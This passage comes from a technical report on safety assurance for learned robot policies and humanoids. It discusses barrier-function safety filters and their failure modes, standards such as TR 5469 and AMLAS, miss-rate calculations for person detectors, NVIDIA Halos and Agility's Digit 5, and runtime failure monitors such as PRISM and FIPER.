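The percentages are not comparable between studies. Agarwal's simulation, for example, counts any episode in which the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm, even without a recorded contact. Counting only recorded contacts gives 53.9% without the filter and 13.2% with it.

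The filters clearly help, but contact still occurred in 9% to 27% of simulated episodes, even though the method has a mathematical proof. Poor vision explains only part of this. In one of Agarwal's conditions, where an obstacle moved 300 mm away during the task, the collision rate was 46.0% without the filter, 22.4% with it, and 18.4% when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and position. Likely causes of the remaining collisions include the unguarded elbow and upper arm, and the approximation the filter uses to predict how each link moves.

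Task success did not fall in every test, partly because a collision can itself ruin a task, but some losses don't show in the averages. In the SafeLIBERO tasks that vary the object to pick up, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter reduced success from 49.5% to 39.0%. In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of episodes that avoided the obstacle but left the task unfinished rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. The policy gets no signal that the filter has changed its commands, so it may keep commanding motion along a blocked path.

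The tests on real robots are small. Three contacts in 16 episodes are compatible with a true contact rate from 4% to 46%. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran a real arm that put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. The value of h stayed positive throughout, but this demonstration does not give a failure rate.

In Liu and colleagues' test of the filter, the operator deliberately moved the tool toward the wrong switch in every round, and the filter stopped it each time. Both incomplete tasks occurred in rounds where the robot could not reach the newly chosen switch. The robot stood in place throughout, and the switches carried no electricity.

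### Where the premises break down

The filter can protect only the shape in its model. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the held object out of the model, collision avoidance fell from 91.2% to 76.7%. In the warehouse, the model must include the tote, which sticks out in front of the robot and may slip in its grip. A humanoid can also hit itself. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports simulations in which the robot's hand passed more than 5 cm into its torso without a barrier function but stayed clear with one, even though the filter's model of the robot was inexact.

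Perception is a harder problem, because h depends on where the filter estimates the worker to be. In six of 624 episodes, Agarwal's system gave the obstacle a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded a different object. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests learned filters and finds that they work more reliably with true object positions than with camera images. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard using the same model of the world as the policy cannot protect a pedestrian whom that model misses. The premises of independence and correctness then both fail.

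They recommend layers like those of a nuclear plant, where a limitation system keeps the reactor within bounds and a separate shutdown system provides the safety guarantee. The humanoid could have a camera-based barrier filter and, behind it, a safety-rated laser scanner that triggers a stop for any object it detects. The filter would then need only modest assurance, because it would serve only to keep emergency stops rare. The stop would still depend on the balance software, for which nobody has established a failure rate.

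The robot's physical limits can also leave the filter without a permitted command. When a worker is 2 m away, the rule in the example allows a closing speed of 0.5 m/s. If the worker walks toward the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot would have to retreat at 1.1 m/s, which is faster than it can walk. If the robot stands still, a worker approaching at that speed breaks the rule at any distance under 4.2 m. A fixed arm has the same problem at its base. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) observes that no command can protect the base from an approaching obstacle. The maker should therefore claim only that the robot will not walk into anyone, and deal separately with people who walk into the robot.

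A filter's safety depends heavily on what it does when no command satisfies its rule. Agarwal's filter passes on the policy's original command, which is the worst choice for a safety case. Liu and colleagues' filter holds the arm still, which is much safer. However, the hold had no time limit, and in one round the arm stayed frozen for 61 seconds until the operator intervened. A walking robot would need a fallback that also works mid-stride.

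Delay can also break the guarantee, because the barrier condition assumes that the robot moves at the speed the filter sends. Suppose its actual speed lags by 1.27 s, the worst-case stopping time in Ding and colleagues' work cell. With the example's settings, a robot approaching a stationary worker at 1 m/s would come within about 0.7 m instead of stopping at 1 m. Reducing α to 0.28 per second prevents this, but the robot then starts to slow about 4.6 m away.

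Such violations occur on real robots. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) proves that its filter keeps a simple model of a robot safe, but h briefly became negative on a G1 because the robot followed speed commands poorly. In Liu and colleagues' test, the commanded position always kept the 50 mm margin from the wrong switch, but the arm lagged behind it and came within 49.04 mm. Their control loop also overran its nominal 20 ms cycle 461 times. *CBF-RL* (2025) uses barrier functions to train a humanoid's policy, partly because noisy estimates of the robot's position make a filter harder to use during operation.

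None of these filters guarantees that a humanoid stays upright. Liu and colleagues left balance to a learned policy outside the filter. Engineers could add a second barrier function for balance, such as one that keeps the capture point within reach of the next footstep, but this balance rule may conflict with the distance rule. If a worker steps in front of a robot that has one foot in the air, the distance rule requires the robot to stop, while the balance rule requires it to put its foot down about 30 cm ahead, perhaps where the worker is standing. The maker has to decide which rule takes priority and show that the result is acceptable.

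A proof covers only the hazards represented in h. A distance rule does not prevent the household robot from leaving a blanket on a heater. It can also block useful work, because a robot that must stay 1 m away from a worker cannot take a tote from the worker's hands. Liu and colleagues allow intended contact by removing the chosen switch from the filter's constraints. In simulation, this also let the robot's middle finger press on the guard around a button with a force of 8 to 9 N. Permitting only the index fingertip to touch the button prevented the unwanted contact. A handover would need similarly detailed rules for each part of the robot's and the worker's hands.

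### Proofs about the layer's software

A valid barrier condition does not guarantee safety if the program that applies it has a bug. Formal verification uses mathematics to check a model of the software against a precise requirement. One formal verification tool, a model checker, can examine every sequence of events that the model allows, whereas a test runs the software only on selected inputs.

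Yan and colleagues connect this work to the safety case. An engineer models the control software as states and transitions in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, and writes each requirement in a restricted form of English. Their tools translate the requirement into a formal statement and send it to a suitable checker. One checker searches for forbidden sequences of events, another calculates probabilities, and a theorem prover constructs proofs. The tools then add the result to the safety case as evidence and can repeat the process when the software changes. The case studies include a mail-delivery robot, an adaptive robot that removes screws, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle and a high-voltage controller that could cause a fire.

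One requirement for the humanoid might be that if the filter finds no permitted command, the robot starts its fallback stop within 0.2 seconds. This kind of check could have exposed the missing time limit in Liu and colleagues' filter before the arm froze, if the model had included the failed geometry check that caused the hold. Formal methods work well here because the logic of a safety layer is small and trials can easily miss its rare combinations of events.

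The result applies to the model, so the maker must also show that the program on the robot matches the model and runs fast enough. The check also cannot establish that a camera has located a worker correctly.

### When the assumptions hold only some of the time

Some proofs account for randomness. Yang and colleagues' filter limits the commands sent to a G1 humanoid's learned walking policy. They recorded how far the robot's movement differed from its commands, trained a model of the error, and required the barrier function h to stay high enough on average after each step. From this they derived an upper bound on the probability that the robot leaves the safe set within a given number of steps. The G1 walked among pedestrians outdoors using only its own sensors.

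Such a bound can weaken quickly as the period it covers gets longer. For example, a robot is 2 m from a worker, with h = 1 m, and its filter keeps the expected value of h at 99% or more of its current value at each control step. If random errors in h have a standard deviation of 5 cm per step and never exceed 20 cm, Yang and colleagues' formula gives a probability of violation of at most 0.2% over ten steps and at most 78% over 100 steps. The true probability may be much lower, but a bound of 78% is useless in a safety case. Such a proof can therefore support a claim about one brief encounter more easily than a claim about a whole shift.

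Verification can also support a probability that a guard has no faults at all. Bloomfield and Rushby call a very strongly assured guard of this kind "possibly perfect". Suppose the policy outputs a dangerous command in one encounter in 1,000, and engineers can justify 99% confidence that the guard is perfect. The probability that both fail in an encounter is then at most one in 100,000. Unlike multiplying two ordinary failure rates, this calculation does not require evidence that the policy and the guard fail independently, because a perfect guard never fails, whatever the policy does. The reasoning works for a guard that enforces an aircraft's airspace limit, but not for one that relies on a neural network to detect people, because nobody would call that guard perfect.

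The humanoid's maker can instead add up the probabilities that each of the proof's assumptions fails. In an invented example, the layer misses the worker in one encounter in 1,000, has no safe command in one in 2,000, and acts too late in one in 10,000. The proof then fails to apply in at most 0.16% of encounters, and in fewer if some of these failures coincide. With 200 encounters per shift, this is up to about once every three shifts.

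Most of those lapses would not lead to a collision, because the policy usually keeps clear of people. But the maker cannot rely on that in the safety case without evidence about the policy, and the safety layer was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary. The maker also cannot assume that the policy will behave well when the layer fails, because a dark aisle may affect both the policy and the layer.

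The proof is still valuable because it replaces an open-ended question about everything the VLA might do with a few rates that engineers can measure and improve. In the example, if the system missed workers a tenth as often, lapses would fall to about one every seven shifts, and the lack of a safe command would then be the most common cause.

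## Tests of AI that detects people

The warehouse humanoid's speed limit and safety layer both depend on detecting workers anywhere in the aisle. Some makers want to do this with a neural network that finds people in camera images. Engineers disagree about whether such a network belongs in a safety function.

### Scanners or neural networks

One side would keep machine learning out of safety functions. A safety-rated laser scanner sweeps a beam across a plane and triggers a stop when any object enters a set zone. It does not classify objects, so it cannot mistake a crouching worker for a carton, and assessors know how to check it. Existing rules tend to favour this side. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in functional safety, notes that mature functional safety standards don't cover AI and that some forbid it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional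 Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the ISO/IEC report's text unchanged.

The other side replies that a robot has to approach objects to do its job. A scanner that stops the robot for anything within a few metres would also stop it in front of the shelf that holds the tote. Someone then has to mute the scanner (temporarily suspend its protection) near shelves, where workers crouch. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a humanoid maker argues that a robot coming down an aisle must first recognise "a human, not a stone pillar".

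How much this matters depends on how cluttered the site is. Suppose the robot slows from 1 m/s to 0.35 m/s, instead of stopping, within 5 m of any unidentified object. Passing an object then takes 29 seconds instead of 10. With 60 such objects per shift, the robot loses about 19 minutes, which could be acceptable in a tidy warehouse. With 600, it loses more than three hours.

A scanner is also awkward to mount on a humanoid. A driverless truck can carry one close to the floor, but a humanoid's lower legs would swing it around. A scanner on the example robot's pelvis would be about 0.9 m up, where a level beam could pass over a worker bent down at a low shelf. If the robot's body tilts by 3°, the beam also moves up or down by 26 cm at a distance of 5 m.

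The warehouse owner could avoid many of these problems by mounting safety-rated scanners at both ends of each aisle, if people can enter only there. The robot would slow down whenever someone was in its aisle. This setup needs no machine learning and works well if people and robots seldom share an aisle. In a busy aisle or a living room, the robot would move slowly nearly all the time, so the case for a network that recognises people is much stronger there.

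### How TR 5469 classifies AI

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their influence on a safety function. The warehouse examples below are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make automated decisions | Network detects a worker and triggers a stop |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but cannot make automated decisions | Network reports a dirty camera lens |
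| B1 | Helps only during development, for a function that can make automated decisions | AI tool tunes the stop logic before sale |
| B2 | Helps only during development, without automated decisions | AI tool suggests test scenes |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | VLA influences how often the robot approaches people |
| D | Is outside the safety function and too well isolated to affect it | Voice assistant runs on a separate computer |

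The report also defines three technology classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, no such methods are known. One product can contain technology from several classes. For example, the ordinary software library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely Class II or III.

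At level D, existing standards are enough for any class. At every other level, Class II needs an "appropriate set of requirements", and the report gives no acceptable route for Class III. A detector that triggers the humanoid's stop is at level A1, so its maker has to show that the detector belongs in Class II.

At every level except D, the scheme also requires developers to finish training the AI before use. One of the report's examples of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. This describes a VLA fairly well, because its movements determine how often the safety layer intervenes. A VLA that keeps learning at work would have to qualify for level D instead, which is hard to argue.

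Level C also includes AI that provides extra protection, as long as the risk would be acceptable without it. An example is a camera network that slows the robot early, with a scanner behind it to trigger the stop. But if the network is allowed to mute the scanner, a worker the network misses loses the scanner's protection too. The network then seems to belong in A1, even though its software has not changed.

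The classification is useful for deciding how much evidence a network needs, but it doesn't set a permitted miss rate. Assessors could also disagree about whether the available methods are good enough to put a detector in Class II.

### TS 22440 and PAS 8800

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the project exists because the general functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 sets requirements for processes, methods and system designs. The requirements apply to AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. Makers are to use Part 1 alongside existing functional safety standards.

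The specification is late for robots now in development. Comments on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, closed on 11 April 2026. In June, the chip maker NVIDIA still called TS 22440 "upcoming". NVIDIA and Agility both contribute to it. Companies often help write the standards for their own products, but their involvement is another reason to want outside reviewers.

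Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), which includes a section of requirements for conformity. It describes a framework for the whole life of an AI system, from safety requirements and data quality to the evidence for a safety argument. The framework covers both malfunctions, such as a broken camera, and insufficient performance, such as a misread image. A humanoid maker can borrow the approach but cannot claim conformity, because the document applies to road vehicles. Following it also would not settle whether EU law requires an outside assessment of the detector.

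### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for assuring a machine-learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe its six stages in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Each stage produces evidence and a GSN template for part of the safety argument. The paper's worked example is a car's stop-sign detector, but a person detector for the warehouse would go through the same stages.

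In the first stage, scoping, engineers assign the detector its share of a system safety requirement without yet mentioning machine learning. For the car, they decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, then consider how many signs the car passes and how many video frames show each one. They require the detector to find a sign within 80 m in 95% of frames, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

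The humanoid needs about 5 m between itself and an approaching worker, including room to fall. If its software needs five frames, at ten frames per second, to decide, the worker and the robot come 1.3 m closer in that half second. The detector must therefore find people from about 6.3 m away.

In the second stage, engineers translate the requirement into measurable properties of the model. Paterson and colleagues use a score called mean average precision, which combines missed objects, false alarms and the accuracy of the boxes the model draws around objects. The score must be at least 0.90, even in rain, fog, glare or darkness, or when something partly hides the sign. A single score is risky for a person detector, because good results on standing workers can hide bad results on crouching ones. The maker should set a separate limit on missed people for each posture.

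The third stage concerns data, which largely takes the place of a written specification. AMLAS asks for four properties:

- Relevance: The images should resemble what the robot's own cameras record, including their height and sway.
- Completeness: The images should include every realistic combination of the conditions that matter. Five postures, three light levels, three degrees of obstruction, four kinds of clothing and three distances give 540 combinations.
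- Accuracy: The people who label the images should mark a worker's whole body, even if a rack hides half of it.
- Balance: The data should include enough crouching workers, even though they are rare in ordinary footage.

In the car example, the developers had too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones. A warehouse can get images of crouching people by asking its workers to crouch. The household robot needs images of crawling babies and of people lying on the floor, which the warehouse data would not include.

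In the fourth stage, developers train many candidate models and record the reasons for their choices. They compare the candidates on internal test data and weigh missed objects against false alarms. At ten frames per second, a false alarm in 1% of frames would mean 2,880 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. If the robot stopped for each one, the owner would soon want to raise the detection threshold, which would make the detector miss more people.

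Verification, the fifth stage, uses data that the developers have never had access to. This data should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases, such as a worker in grey overalls kneeling behind a tote in dim light. Engineers can sometimes add a mathematical proof that a small change to an image, such as a little fog, will not change the result. The proof covers only the images they check, and Paterson and colleagues note that the technique does not yet scale to many industrial networks. It also works better for fog than for changes in posture, because no simple formula turns a picture of a standing worker into one of a crouching worker.

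In the last stage, developers check the model on the robot's own computer. They often store a network's weights less precisely to make it run faster, which can reduce its accuracy, so they have to repeat the tests on the final hardware. They also record assumptions, such as the camera type and the workers' usual clothing, and monitor whether these still hold. Another team that used AMLAS for a prostate cancer tool found a hazard during deployment that they had missed in the design stages. The tool could classify tissue correctly but mark too little of it.

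Other teams have applied AMLAS to pedestrian emergency braking, wildfire alerts and sepsis treatment. These uses show that engineers can apply the method in quite different fields, but not that it reduces injuries. Paterson and colleagues list open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics and justify the choice of data. AMLAS covers only the machine-learned component, so the maker still needs a safety argument for the rest of the robot.

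### Why a frame score is not a failure rate

Suppose the finished detector misses a person in 1% of frames, and the robot slows down if it detects a person in at least one of five consecutive frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing a person in all five is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion.

But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a network that fails to recognise a crouching worker in the first frame will probably fail in the next four. In the extreme case, 1% of workers are crouching, and the detector misses them in every frame but never misses anyone else. Its overall miss rate per frame is still 1%, but the probability of five misses in a row rises to 1%.

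Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. If a detector misses a share q of workers in every frame, and misses everyone else at random with probability r per frame, its overall share of missed frames is q + (1 − q)r and the probability of five misses in a row is q + (1 − q)r⁵. All four detectors in this table miss 1% of frames. The last column assumes 200 encounters per shift.

| Workers missed in every frame (q) | Random misses among other workers (r) | Five misses in a row | Workers missed |
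|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.00000001% | One in 50 million shifts |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.1% | One in five shifts |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | One per shift |
| 1% | 0 | 1% | Two per shift |

If a test report gives only the frame score, readers cannot tell these detectors apart. The stop-sign requirement has the same problem if testers pool the frames from all signs, because a detector could find signs in 95% of frames while completely missing one sign in twenty. The requirement should apply to each sign, or each worker, separately.

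More frames do not help if the detector always misses a particular worker. A second network trained on similar images may have the same weakness. A different kind of sensor, such as a thermal camera, is more promising, but the maker still has to measure how often both sensors miss the same worker. If each sensor misses 1% of workers and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause, the pair misses about 0.11% of workers, compared with 0.01% if all misses were independent.

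Suppressing false alarms also makes the robot more likely to miss a person. If it reacts only when it detects a person in at least three of the five frames, the miss probability rises from one in 10 billion to about one in 100,000, even if the errors are independent.

The frame score alone is not enough to estimate a PFHD, because it is consistent with very different rates of missed workers. With 25 encounters per hour, the independent calculation gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ missed workers per hour, which appears better than PL e requires. The crouching case gives 0.25 per hour, which is 100 million times as high.

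A PFHD (probability of dangerous failure per hour) leaves out systematic weaknesses, so even an accurate rate of missed workers would not be one. A network that misses a crouching worker will probably miss the next one in the same posture and light. The rate also depends on the site. If the share of workers who crouch rises from 1% to 5%, a detector that always misses them will miss five times as many crouching workers, even though its hardware is equally reliable. The safety case therefore needs a PFHD for the camera, computer and stop circuit, and a separate miss rate per encounter for the network.

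Measuring that miss rate is difficult. To keep missed workers below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for PL d, the detector could miss no more than one worker in 25 million encounters. A fleet of 20 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would take 12.5 years to have that many encounters. The comparison is somewhat harsh because most missed workers would not be hurt, but it shows why testing alone is unlikely to justify relying on a network as the only protection against a serious injury.

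Testers should also count people instead of frames. A set of 100,000 frames may show only 50 people. If the detector finds all 50, its true miss rate for similar people could still be as high as 6%.

### Digit 5 and Halos for Robotics

The leading industrial attempt to put such a detector into a humanoid's safety system comes from Agility and NVIDIA. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the safety system of its robot, Digit, developed. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller. Agility next added an onboard safety controller, separate from the main control system, and a controlled stop before power-off. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that this controller's safety functions meet PL d. Agility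 still kept these robots behind barriers, so their operating hours don't show how well they would detect people in a shared aisle.

Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) introduced the robot on 15 September. Agility uses "cooperative safety" to mean that the robot shares a space with people without barriers but keeps a safe distance, so the term does not cover handing a tote to someone. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Digit 5 uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and can then stop or sit down. It also gives visual and audible signals before it moves.

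On 22 June, NVIDIA (2026) launched Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software for robot safety, with Agility as its first user. Agility's robot Digit is to run its onboard detection of people on Halos's computer, IGX Thor. This computer includes a "safety island", a small processor separate from those that run the AI. The island has its own power supply, clock and connections, so it can still act if the main processor crashes.

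The island does not solve the SOTIF problem of the crouching worker. If the network misses the worker and classifies the aisle as empty, the island may process that output correctly and still let the robot walk on.

Digit is NVIDIA's example of "inside-out" safety, which relies on sensors on the robot. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* contrasts this with "outside-in" safety, which uses cameras fixed to the building. In NVIDIA's open-source outside-in design, one program detects and tracks people in the images. A second checks for problems such as a blocked camera or an unfamiliar scene. A third combines the reports from several cameras and discards old ones. A fourth, on the safety island, decides whether to stop the robot, change its speed or mute its onboard protection.

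NVIDIA's example is a forklift that loads trailers. Its onboard sensors register the trailer's walls and cargo as obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops. When the cameras show the forklift inside the trailer and nobody in the loading area, the system mutes the onboard protection. It restores the protection when someone enters or the images deteriorate.

Fixed cameras could find a worker hidden from the warehouse humanoid by a rack or a carried tote. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on sensing beyond the robot and on a handheld device that lets a person stop it. A worker the cameras miss still has the robot's onboard protection if the cameras can only slow or stop the robot, but may have none if they can also mute that protection. The warehouse owner should therefore let the cameras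 add restrictions but not remove them, at least until someone has measured how often they miss people.

### What assessors have inspected

NVIDIA runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which checks whether a company has integrated Halos correctly into its product. The lab compares the product with Halos components that assessors have already examined, then issues an inspection certificate and a report. The company takes these to an outside body, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides whether to certify the complete system. This should avoid repeated work. But NVIDIA sells the platform its lab inspects, so the outside body's decision should carry more weight.

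The table gives the status that the two companies have described.

| Item | Status | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab | Accredited as an inspection body | ANAB, a US accreditation body |
| Thor chip and Halos Core software | Inspected against ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars | TÜV SÜD |
| IGX Thor, Halos OS and the sensor link | Inspection of readiness for certification under way in June 2026 | TÜV Rheinland |
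| Trailer-loading forklift | Safety concept inspected | TÜV Rheinland |
| Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity | In NVIDIA's inspection programme; no completed inspection announced | NVIDIA's lab |
| Complete Digit robot | Third-party certification planned | Not named |

NVIDIA's product page calls the IGX hardware "certified" but refers readers to the assessment documents for the exact scope. According to the company's more specific June announcement, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the robot platform, and TÜV SÜD's completed inspection used a car standard. Inspecting a safety concept for a forklift also establishes much less than certifying a humanoid.

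Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, and on 11 November MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) still described it as in development. Agility intends to measure how well its AI performs, identify the causes of failures and monitor the robots after delivery. These aims are sensible, but *Built for the Real World* gives no miss rate for people. NVIDIA's announcement cites 18,600 engineering years on vehicle safety, but that figure does not show how often Digit will miss a worker kneeling at a low shelf. Before removing the barriers, a buyer should ask for the miss rate per encounter for each posture, how many different people were in the tests, and whether any certificate covers the detector in aisles like the buyer's.

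## Experiments with runtime monitors

A safety layer applies a rule that engineers wrote in advance, such as a minimum distance from a worker. Nobody can write such a rule for some dangers, because too many factors interact. For example, a humanoid's ability to reach a safe standing position from mid-stride depends on dozens of joint positions and speeds, the floor, and what its arms might hit. A learned monitor estimates from data whether the robot can still do this. Engineers collect examples that ended well and badly, train a small network to tell them apart, and run it alongside the robot's policy. The network's score is not proven correct, so a safety case can use it only with measured error rates.

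### Would the robot survive a stop ordered now?

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a monitor for the emergency stop. The stop command starts a fallback controller, which brings the robot to a standing pose with both feet on the floor. The command can come at any moment, and the fallback works better at some moments than at others.

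The paper defines the stoppability of a state as the probability that the fallback, started in that state, reaches the standing pose within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or an overstretched joint. Control engineers call this a reach-avoid problem. A state counts as stoppable if the probability meets a chosen threshold. The result holds only for one fallback controller, so updating that controller changes which states are stoppable.

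The test robot was a Unitree G1 that picked up an object from a conveyor cart, walked to another area and released it. The team could not return a real robot to the middle of a stride thousands of times, and each failed stop might have broken it. They therefore recorded the robot's state during 40 real runs, loaded the recorded states into a simulator, started the fallback there and labeled whether it succeeded. The tests in simulation used data from a separate set of simulated runs. A network trained on thousands of yes-or-no labels learns to output something close to a probability.

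Nearly 30% of the states sampled during normal operation were unsafe. Usually the robot kept its balance with its legs still, but its arms hit something on their way to the final pose because the fallback controller had no information about the surroundings. The risk was highest during picking and placing and low during walking. In the warehouse, a stop ordered while the robot reaches into a shelf could swing an arm into the rack or a worker. A fallback that first withdraws the arms along the path they took in might remove much of this risk without any monitor.

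Labelling more states that are obviously safe does little to improve the network. PRISM trains a first monitor on three runs and finds where its errors are largest. It then takes many states from those parts of the next three runs and few from the rest, and repeats the process. The table compares this with sampling evenly over time.

| Test | Sampling | Runs | Labelled states | Unsafe states missed | Safe states flagged |
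|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | PRISM | 54 | 7,339 | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| Simulation | Even | 30 | 7,212 | 21.7% | 3.6% |
| Simulation | Even | 54 | 12,564 | 10.8% | 5.2% |
| Real G1 | PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 5.9% | 30.0% |
| Real G1 | Even | 20 | 4,169 | 11.3% | 17.8% |
| Real G1 | Even | 33 | 6,820 | 6.7% | 22.7% |

PRISM was roughly as good at finding unsafe states as sampling the same runs evenly, and it needed about 40% fewer labels. Its advantage was larger when both methods used the same number of labels, but that result is harder to interpret because PRISM also drew on more runs.

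The real-robot test used five new runs, again labelled by replaying the recorded states in the simulator. The monitor flagged 94.1% of the states that the simulator labelled unsafe, but the physical robot may not have failed in them. The monitor did not trigger any stops during the test. It flagged 30% of the safe states, so stopping the robot at each flag would have left it little time to work.

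Engineers can adjust a runtime monitor's threshold so that it misses fewer unsafe states, but it will then flag more safe ones. In simulation, the strictest setting missed 0.6% of unsafe states and flagged 38% of safe ones. A middle setting got about 6% of each wrong, and the loosest missed 18% of unsafe states and flagged 1% of safe ones.

The monitor worked well despite changes to joint damping and motor settings, but it was less reliable when ground friction changed. On a floor with more grip than in training, its miss rate rose from 11.2% to 25.3%, probably because the feet no longer slipped slightly during a hard stop and the robot tipped over them instead. The monitor would need to be tested again if a warehouse owner laid rubber matting in an aisle.

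Sun and colleagues mistakenly argue that catching more than 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, a reliability grade roughly comparable to PL d. A SIL 2 function may fail in up to one in 100 demands only if those demands come no more than about once a year. A monitor that works continuously must have fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. SIL 2 also sets requirements for hardware and software development that an accuracy score can't replace. Ding and colleagues seem to describe PRISM's output better in the Siemens work-cell study, which shares three authors with Sun and colleagues' paper. They call it a probabilistic confidence and not a certifiable guarantee.

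It is also unclear what the robot should do when the monitor raises an alarm. Sun and colleagues want it to stop before it enters a state from which stopping is unsafe. But this robot routinely entered such states when it picked something up, so with that rule it might never finish a pick. For the warehouse, a better use of the monitor may be to keep the robot from reaching into a shelf while a worker is close.

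### Detecting that a learned policy is about to fail

A larger group of monitors predicts whether a policy will fail at its task, for example by missing a grasp or freezing. These predictions are only indirect evidence about safety, because most failed grasps hurt nobody and a robot can nearly hit someone and still deliver its tote.

The monitors rely on warning signs such as an unfamiliar scene or indecision, when the policy's planned movements scatter widely or keep changing. Another sign is the pattern of activity inside the policy's network, which can differ between successful and failed runs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) showed that engineers can build a detector from successful runs alone, so they don't have to stage dangerous failures to train one.

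*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines the first two signs in a monitor called FIPER. To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER compares the outputs of two networks. One has fixed random settings, and the other is trained to imitate it using only scenes from successful runs. Their outputs are similar on familiar scenes and differ more on new ones. To measure indecision, FIPER samples a batch of possible movements from the policy and calculates how scattered they are. It raises an alarm only when both scores, each totaled over a short period, are too high. The tests covered sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object in simulation, and folding a rope and pushing a chair with real robots.

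*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested several monitors on simulated arms, including a very simple one that measures how long the gripper has barely moved. The table compares this monitor with three versions of FIPER on two VLAs.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, threshold without a guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% of maximum run length |
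| FIPER, threshold with a guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| FIPER, same guarantee method, either sign is enough | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Barely moving gripper, OpenVLA-OFT | 88% | 7% | 60% |
| Barely moving gripper, π0.5 | 52% | 7% | 59% |

The rows for FIPER and the simple monitor are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. But within FIPER, the earliest alarms came with by far the most false alarms.

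Monitors perform worse on tasks they have not seen before, which matters for a general-purpose robot. *SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that reads a VLA's internal features. The real-arm experiments covered 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, and left three tasks out of training. On those three, no method gave a failed run a higher failure score than a successful one more than 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

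In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted a detection only if the alarm came no later than the failure. They trained their monitor on the part of each run before the failure, so that it would learn what leads up to a failure rather than its aftermath. In simulation, this training helped most with unfamiliar skills. On unseen tasks with a real robot, the monitor caught about 26% of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would catch at most about 20%.

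High scores can also be misleading, because in many simulated benchmarks a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues until time is up. All 262 failures in the *RESCUE* tests ran to the time limit, and a score that only counted elapsed time separated them perfectly from the successes. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used only the early part of each run, the simple monitor's ranking score dropped from 97.9% to 63.7%.

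The monitor in *ReAP* (2026) predicts the consequences of a proposed movement before the robot carries it out. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes a variant of the *SAFE* detector whose developers try to prepare it for new conditions by adding contrasting images and instructions to its training and calibration.

### How conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold

Most of these monitors output a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Many monitors use conformal prediction, which sets this threshold using data from successful runs.

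Suppose the robot completes 19 successful runs, and engineers record the monitor's highest score in each. They set the threshold at the highest of these 19 values. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it ranks highest, and so causes a false alarm, is one in 20, or 5%. This is true regardless of how the scores are distributed or how good the monitor is.

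Römer and colleagues calibrated the monitor for each real-robot task on ten successful runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in 11. They also trained the monitor on the same runs, which they acknowledge weakens the guarantee.

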